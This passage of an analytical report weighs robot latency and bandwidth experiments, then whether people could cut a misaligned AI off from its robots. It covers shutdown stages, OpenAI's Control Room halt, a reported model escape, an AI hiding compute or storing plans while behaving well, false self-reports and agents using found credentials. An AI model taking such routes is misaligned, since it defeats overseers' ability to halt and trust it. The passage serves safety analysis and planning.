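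Pohland and colleagues then moved π0.5 to a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia workstation serving as an edge computer. The robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time over a near-perfect connection. Adding a varying delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way reduced success to 70 per cent. Replacing the Spark with the faster A100 brought it back to 80 per cent. Success at steering a wheeled robot round a hidden obstacle fell from 100 to 80 per cent under the same conditions.

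These differences are small for the number of runs. The team ran each task 20 times when comparing onboard computers. If they did the same here, a fall from 80 to 70 per cent is a difference of two runs. Two batches of 20 runs with the same true success rate of 75 per cent would differ by two or more successes over half the time. The Thor took 84 milliseconds longer than the A100 to compute each chunk with no drop in success rate, so an extra 20 milliseconds seems unlikely to matter much unless the Spark was already close to its limit. Jitter may have reduced success more than the average delay did. The gap between the Thor and the Orin, at 16 successes against 6, is much too large to attribute to chance.

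Bandwidth was a clearer obstacle. Ordinary video compression, which discards some detail, cut the three cameras' stream from about 100 megabits a second to 12 or 6.5, but the robot then failed more often. A separate program that maps the objects in a room also did worse with less data. Halving the width and height of its images cut the data rate from 20 to 5.4 megabits a second, and the program found only 85 per cent of the objects it had found before. At full resolution but one image a second, it found 71 per cent. Policies trained on compressed images might lose less performance.

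Robots that share a network also delay one another's traffic. As Pohland and colleagues added robots to a Wi-Fi network, each sending 50 megabits a second, another device's average round-trip time rose to almost 25 milliseconds, and the standard deviation reached 50 milliseconds. A fleet's own camera streams can therefore cause the jitter that makes remote control unreliable.

### Adding current images onboard

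The methods described so far send finished actions from the server to the robot. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces CloudEdgeVLA, which instead sends a summary of the task that goes out of date more slowly. A 7-billion-parameter model in the cloud produces this summary, a set of numbers, from an image and an instruction. A small network beside the robot combines the latest summary with a current camera image and chooses the movement without waiting for the cloud.

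The two models learn this division of labour in training. In each training example, the cloud model summarises the current image and, separately, an older one from up to 20 steps earlier. The small network has to produce the same correct action from the current image and either summary. Details such as the exact position of the hand are useless in an old summary, so the cloud model learns to send what stays true for longer, such as the goal and the rough stage of the task.

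Peng and colleagues tested this on LIBERO's ordinary tasks with a random delay of up to 40 steps, or two seconds at LIBERO's usual 20 steps a second. CloudEdgeVLA succeeded 64 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the group of tasks, compared with 92 to 98 per cent without delay. Under the same delay, VLASH succeeded at most 6.4 per cent of the time, and three ordinary policies at most 3 per cent.

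Delay was disastrous here even though the objects were stationary, because the robot kept moving while acting on images that showed its arm where it had been a second earlier. The ordinary policies could have avoided this by stopping to wait for each reply, so the comparison measures CloudEdgeVLA against other policies that keep moving on old images, not against the best a simple robot could do.

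An experiment with a real robot arm is more persuasive, though small. The arm had to put a toy bear in a box, and in half the trials the experimenters moved the target by up to 10 centimetres while the arm was reaching. The table shows successes out of ten.

| Added round trip | CloudEdgeVLA, target still | VLASH, target still | CloudEdgeVLA, target moved | VLASH, target moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
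| None | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 400 ms | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 1,000 ms | 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

With an extra second of delay, the robot still coped with a moved target most of the time. Most of the action model can therefore run on a distant server, provided that some vision processing stays on the robot, even though the model belongs to the middle layer of control, which seemed the hardest to move.

It is less certain how little computing can stay on the robot. In the simulated tests, replacing the small vision network with a much larger one raised success by only 0.6 points, which suggests that modest onboard hardware would be enough. But in the trial with the bear, the part meant to run on the robot ran on a workstation with a powerful gaming GPU. Peng and colleagues also warn that after a long disconnection even the summary of the task goes out of date, so the robot still needs a fallback.

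### Choosing where and when to ask

A robot can also depend less on the network by choosing when to send data. Stanford HAI describes an earlier algorithm, developed by Sandeep Chinchali and colleagues, that weighs the state of the network against how unfamiliar the scene is to the robot, and uploads images only when the help is likely to be worth the delay. In some vision tasks it performed almost two and a half times as well as the methods they compared it with.

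The method that Liu and colleagues developed for patchy Wi-Fi chooses the place. Their simulated robot moved at 0.22 metres a second between destinations 5 to 6 metres apart, and its cloud model took about six seconds to answer. The robot planned each request in four steps:

1. It estimated the full round trip from the upload time, recent computing times and a safety margin.
2. It listed the places ahead that it could visit without adding more than four seconds to its journey.
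3. It ruled out places with a weak signal, and places from which it could not reach another well-connected spot in time to receive the answer.
4. It picked the place that gave the shortest route.

The ranges in the table cover three different spacings between destinations, with 55 runs at each.

| Method | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Choose where to ask | 95–100% |
| Ask early, without choosing where | 65–91% |
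| Ask every ten seconds | 78–98% |
| Ask just early enough to cover the computing time | 38–47% |
| Stop at each destination, then ask | 33–42% |

Stopping to wait was the worst or nearly the worst method here, although it is usually the safe response to delay. A robot that stopped in a dead spot got stuck, because it couldn't send its request and wouldn't move until it received an answer. A simple onboard rule, such as driving back to the last place with a signal, might have rescued many of these robots, but Liu and colleagues did not include one in the comparison.

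### Sorting tasks by speed

How much delay a task can stand depends mainly on how fast things move and how precise the robot has to be. If the robot assumes that an object is still where the camera last saw it, then:

distance error = speed × delay

| What is moving | Speed | Delay | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plate on a slow conveyor | 0.1 m/s | 100 ms | 1 cm |
| The same plate | 0.1 m/s | 1 s | 10 cm |
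| A person walking | 1.4 m/s | 200 ms | 28 cm |
| A car in a city | 15 m/s | 200 ms | 3 m |

The longest delay a task can stand is the error it allows divided by the speed of the target. A robot that has to place something within 3 centimetres on a plate moving at 0.1 metres a second has 0.3 seconds for both the latency and the time spent working through each chunk of actions. If the plate is standing still, the formula sets no limit.

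Prediction can help, because only the unexpected part of an object's movement then causes an error. It works well over short delays but poorly over long ones. If the robot knows an object's speed and the object then speeds up or brakes, the error is half the acceleration times the square of the delay. For a car braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 centimetres after 200 milliseconds and 2.5 metres after a second. Policies trained only on still objects may not predict movement at all.

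A robot can slow down to reduce the error from its own movement, but this doesn't reduce the error from the movement of a car or a person coming towards it.

Much useful work is slow in this sense, including most housework, stacking shelves, laboratory work, much of farming and building, and repairs to switched-off machines. A robot that runs balance and basic motor skills onboard could do these jobs with a delay of a second or more, pausing when it has to.

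Some harmful activities are slow too, so network latency offers little protection against them. Damaging unwatched equipment, blocking a road and collecting information inside a building rarely depend on a quick reaction. Most of the maintenance needed to run power stations and data centres without people is also slow, although it would demand far more skill and endurance from the robots.

Driving in traffic, flying close to obstacles and physically struggling with a person are fast tasks. A slow task can become fast if people intervene. A robot can take apart an unattended machine at its own pace, but once someone tries to stop it, it has to respond to movements it cannot predict.

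Delay makes a remote model poorly suited to controlling fast activities directly, but these activities do not always need a large model. Waymo's cars cross junctions using onboard software, and some drones in Ukraine can follow an object after losing their radio link. Such activities are possible despite the delay if the machine's own computer handles the quick reactions, and a remote model can still choose the destination.

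## Whether a misaligned AI could be cut off from its robots

Even a remote model that only chooses destinations needs a connection to every robot it directs, and people can break that connection. This is a reason to think remote cognition is safer than putting a capable computer on each robot. Switching off a model in a data centre can remove it from thousands of robots at once, whereas robots that run their own models may have to be stopped one at a time. How much protection this gives depends on who can break the connection, how quickly, and whether they realise they should.

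### What a remote command depends on

A command from a remote model to a robot usually depends on five things: the data-centre computers that run the model, the network that carries the command, the servers of the robot's maker or operator that often relay it, the credentials, such as a digital key, that prove the sender has permission to control the robot, and the robot's own receiver.

| Stage | Who can interrupt it | How fast | Who else suffers |
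|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Its operator, or the power company | Under a minute to several hours | Other users of the model or the building |
| Network | Phone and internet companies, perhaps on a government's orders | Minutes to days | Everyone who relies on the network, including emergency services |
| Maker's or operator's servers | The company that runs them | Minutes, if it has prepared for this | Everyone who uses those robots |
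| Credentials | The company that issues them | When the robot next checks them | Owners whose robots stop working |
| Robot's receiver | Anyone who can safely reach the robot | Seconds for one robot, days for a large fleet | Almost nobody |

The data-centre times come from a working system and a real incident, both at OpenAI. The others are rough estimates.

Switching off robots by hand harms few other people, but it is slow. If 1,000 people each took ten minutes per robot to reach and disable it, they would need about 17 hours to stop 100,000 robots, even if they took no breaks and met no resistance.

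An AI needs all five stages to work, so in principle people have to interrupt only one, but they have to interrupt it completely. Suppose an AI runs in two data centres and can reach its robots over four networks, but all its commands pass through one company's servers. If people cut three of the networks, the AI can still use the fourth. Shutting down the company's servers would stop every command, unless the robots also accept commands from elsewhere.

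### Stopping the model

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for stopping models at the data-centre end. It tracks the jobs that run models on the company's research computers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it stops one:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model that is doing the job.
2. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
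3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has withdrawn permission, the software refuses.

The model's output stops at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order, because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them at every request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

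OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for models at three stages: research, use inside the company and release to outsiders. The 35-second halt applies to research jobs, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A robot company would normally use a public service, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking public services offline. A fleet of robots might therefore take longer than 35 seconds to lose its model.

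The halt is also only one part of the delay:

time until the robots stop = detecting the problem + deciding to act + halting the model + finishing any stored actions

An incident two months earlier shows how long the other parts can take. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. A robot moving at one metre a second would travel 35 metres in 35 seconds and 9 kilometres in two and a half hours.

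### Other computers and stored plans

A central halt works only while the operator controls the computers that run the model. If an AI had copied itself to rented or stolen machines, OpenAI could stop every job in its own data centres without affecting the copy. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut off at a single point. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that once dangerous systems exist, governments would need to focus on how trained models are run, because restrictions on training would come too late.

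It would be much harder for an AI to hide the computers needed to run a huge fleet of robots than those needed for a small group. Ten robots that share a model like DreamZero need only two GPUs, which an AI could rent without attracting attention. A million robots would need about 143,000 GPUs, which would draw about 200 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. Cutting off the computers is therefore a better defence against a huge fleet than against a small group, unless the robots run their own action models and need only a remote planner.

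A server in the same building as the robots could control dozens of them without an internet connection. The robots would keep working through an internet shutdown until someone found the server and switched it off.

Robots may also keep operating after they lose their connection to the cloud model. An action chunk lasts only a second or two, but a program like those Claude wrote for Anthropic's robot dog can run for much longer. A robot with a capable onboard model could pursue a goal until its battery ran out.

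An AI that expected people to cut it off could prepare by storing plans on the robots and setting up local servers, and could behave well until it had done both. Accidental outages like those in Wuhan and San Francisco are a poor guide to what would happen, because nothing in those fleets was trying to keep working.

### When the AI is the authorised controller

People might also not cut the connection because nothing looks wrong. Suppose a warehouse company pays for a model to run its robots. The model has valid credentials, and its commands come from the expected data centre through the usual servers. If the model were misaligned, its commands would still pass every security check, because those checks verify who sent a command, not whether it should be carried out.

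The company would have to notice the problem from the robots' behavior. That may be easy if a robot attacks someone, but much harder if robots slowly move supplies, copy information or do poor maintenance. The company may also rely on the model's own reports, which can be false. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested a Claude model in a simulated office, its reports were often false.

Even a suspicious operator may hesitate, because stopping the fleet is expensive. Suppose a one-day halt costs $1 million and would prevent a takeover that would do $1 billion of damage. The halt is worth its cost if the chance of a takeover is more than 1 in 1,000. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it has a financial reason to wait until the chance exceeds 1 in 100. Waiting may give the AI more time to prepare.

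Giving a separate organisation the power to withdraw credentials would help, and its staff could watch the robots through cameras or sensors that the AI doesn't control. The staff would still need to recognise harmful behaviour and be willing to stop a profitable service.

### Security flaws that exposed whole fleets

An AI without permission would have to obtain it, and some robot makers have protected access poorly. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (October 2026) described an investigation by The Verge into a company that makes talking toy robots. A researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's entire active fleet. TechSpot reports that the robots could also be taken over remotely.

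Robot vacuum cleaners have had similar problems. In July, *Пропылесосил — и слил пароль от Wi-Fi* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a weakness in SharkNinja's cloud system made it possible to control other people's Shark vacuums over the internet.

In both cases, the robots depended on a company's servers to decide who could control them. Neither a robot's computing power nor its connection speed would have protected it, because an order to start cleaning takes very little data and still works if it arrives a second late. The missing protection was authorisation, the check that a sender has permission to give an order. Authorisation can therefore limit an AI even when bandwidth and delay do not, because a robot can reject the AI's orders however good its connection is.

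Humanoids can have security flaws that don't involve the cloud. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two flaws in a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid, each of which could give an outsider full control. One attack started over Bluetooth, a short-range radio connection. It was still unclear which software versions fixed the flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) also mentions a flaw in a military-style robot dog and a new database of robot security flaws, most of which can be exploited without physical contact.

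A flaw in a cloud service can expose a whole fleet at once, but the company can often fix it on its own servers. A Bluetooth flaw exposes only the robots within range of an attacker, but disconnecting them from the internet doesn't protect them, and the maker may have to update every robot to fix it.

People found these flaws, and no misaligned AI used them. But AI agents have used credentials that nobody gave them. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed US Census Bureau data with developer keys they found online, according to TechSpot. No confidential federal records were stolen. Those agents were not controlling robots, but robot services use similar keys.

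Most of the exposed machines could do little physical harm. A toy robot can spy on a family but can't damage a power station. Makers of more dangerous machines may take more care over security, though the flaws in the G1 and the robot dog show that better hardware doesn't guarantee good security.

### Whether a government could stop the robots

A government that wanted to stop robots from many makers would need to know which ones were in use and who could switch them off. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of role-playing exercises that RAND ran to test how officials might respond. In the scenario, an attack through vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players, acting as senior US security officials, first had to respond without knowing who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned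 that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

In all four exercises, the players wanted to shut down the robots and other machines that the attackers might control. They thought the US government had a poor ability to do this, and were unsure whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. It would need the cooperation of the companies that make and operate the machines, many of which might be foreign. Some players suggested building shutdown switches into the hardware, in case attackers had compromised the software. In two exercises, players discussed the implications for security and civil rights.

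Players were also unsure who was behind the attack. They wanted to confront China if it was responsible but cooperate with it if the attacker was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. Isolating suspect data centres and disabling dangerous robots were among the few measures they favoured whoever was to blame.

These are opinions from a discussion, not results from an attempted shutdown. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government staff and the rest were analysts, and they didn't need technical knowledge of robots to take part. Still, their doubts suggest that a government could lose a lot of time working out whom to call.

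### Shutting down the internet

If an AI had spread too widely for anyone to stop it at particular data centres, a government might consider cutting the network itself. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines this for an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. The RAND paper considers three ways to do it:

- **Stop traffic from finding its way between networks.** This would require control of nearly all the companies that run the internet's backbone, most of which are probably outside the United States.
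- **Disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses.** American organisations run most of it, but stored copies would keep working for a while, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Disconnect the physical infrastructure.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Disconnecting all of them quickly is not realistic.

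Vermeer concludes that even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the computers it was using and coordinate that work without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of power and water plants.

Shutting down the internet would block the AI's commands to its robots, but it would also block any shutdown commands the robots' makers sent over it. Robots with stored plans would carry on, so the makers would need to send shutdown commands before the network went down, or the robots would need to stop by themselves when they lost contact.

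The paper's other global options look no better. One is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings might protect many of the computers, the damage to power grids could be enormous, and other countries could mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack. Shielded robots might also survive, while the people fighting them could lose their own computers and electricity.

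The last option is to release other AI programs to use up the computing resources the rogue AI needs, or to find and delete it. This would do less damage to infrastructure, but such programs are speculative and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer finds that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that planning beforehand and preventing the crisis matter more. If people know where the AI is running, cutting power to those data centres, or even to a whole region, would probably do less harm than any global measure. Because the findings concern an AI that has already spread across the world, they have little bearing on one that still runs in a single company's data centre, where a halt could be quick and do little harm.

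### RAND's measures for robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, the RAND paper that proposed limiting onboard compute, also lists measures that manufacturers could build into robots. Vermeer and colleagues present these as examples and say their practical problems still need study.

The ban on wireless signals from unauthorised sources would make it harder for an outsider to hijack a robot, but its effect on remote cognition depends on who counts as authorised. If only human controllers count, it would be illegal for mobile robots to use any remote model, including through services like Dream-1. If a company's AI service also counts, the ban would not stop a misaligned AI running on that service from controlling robots.

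Another measure is to allow software updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged in at an authorised charging station. Nobody could then change a robot's software by radio while it was working. But humanoids run for only a few hours on a charge, so a harmful update from the maker's own servers could reach most of a fleet within a day. If a robot's model runs remotely, the company can also replace it in the data centre without updating the robot.

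Vermeer and colleagues also want robots to carry receivers for a safe-shutdown signal. A robot that gets the signal should go to a safe place and wait for repair, with avoiding people as its first priority and avoiding critical infrastructure as its second. The receiver would be most useful if it worked separately from the robot's main computer, so that an AI in control of that computer couldn't ignore the signal. But anyone who learned to fake the signal could stop every robot in an area.

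A shutdown signal can't stop a robot it doesn't reach. Robots could instead be designed to stop unless they keep receiving permission to work, much as OpenAI's research jobs stop if Control Room breaks down. For example, a robot could check its permission every minute and continue for at most an hour without contact. If the authorities withdrew permission, connected robots would stop within a minute and disconnected ones within an hour. But any outage longer than an hour would stop the entire fleet. A shorter limit would protect better against a misaligned AI but would cause more stoppages like the one in Wuhan.

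Other proposals would restrict the AI more directly. One would allow only narrow AI, specialised in tasks such as navigation, in robots' onboard controllers. Another would bar an AGI from writing or downloading a controller without direct human approval. This would address the danger of an AI leaving programs behind on its robots, but it would also slow useful work, because general models are good at writing control software.

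All these rules would be difficult to enforce. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that some makers would ignore a ban, that others would obey its wording while avoiding its purpose, and that inspectors could struggle to check so many robots. The rules would be most useful for robots from responsible companies, which an AI might otherwise hijack, and would do little about robots built by an AI or by someone working for it.

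### Limiting compute or limiting connectivity

RAND's proposals to limit onboard compute and wireless reception push robot makers in opposite directions. A maker that wants a robot to do varied work has to run the planner in the cloud if the robot may carry only a small computer, but has to give it a larger computer if it may not use the cloud. Rules that require cars to drive safely without a connection, such as those China has adopted for 2027, also push makers toward larger onboard computers.

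| | Restricted connection | Open connection |
|---|---|---|
| **Small onboard computer** | Hard to hijack from a distance, but can do only narrow jobs | A remote AI can direct it, but it loses most of its intelligence when people cut the link |
| **Large onboard computer** | Hard to hijack from a distance, but cutting the link does not stop it | A remote AI can direct it, and it stays capable when people cut the link |

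A small computer with a restricted connection gives the most protection and suits machines such as simple vacuum cleaners, but it rules out the general-purpose robots that companies most want to sell. Vermeer and colleagues accept that few, if any, ways to restrict combinations of abilities come without an economic cost, and they recommend different rules for different places. For example, a robot that is acceptable in an office might be banned from a military command centre.

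For a general-purpose robot, the better choice depends on whether outsiders or a misaligned AI pose the greater danger. Restricting the connection protects best against outsiders because it gives them fewer ways in. Keeping the onboard computer small and the planner remote protects better against a misaligned AI that already has permission to control the robot, if people notice the problem and the AI has no other route to the robot. A large onboard computer would let such an AI leave a capable model on the robot before anyone cut the link.

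However, the onboard computer can't be too small, because a robot following RAND's shutdown rules has to recognise people, keep its balance and find a safe place to stop without help. A computer that can do this may be powerful enough to run a dangerous model a few years later. Regulators could require the robot to run only approved software, but safety would again depend on authorisation and on whoever controls the approvals.
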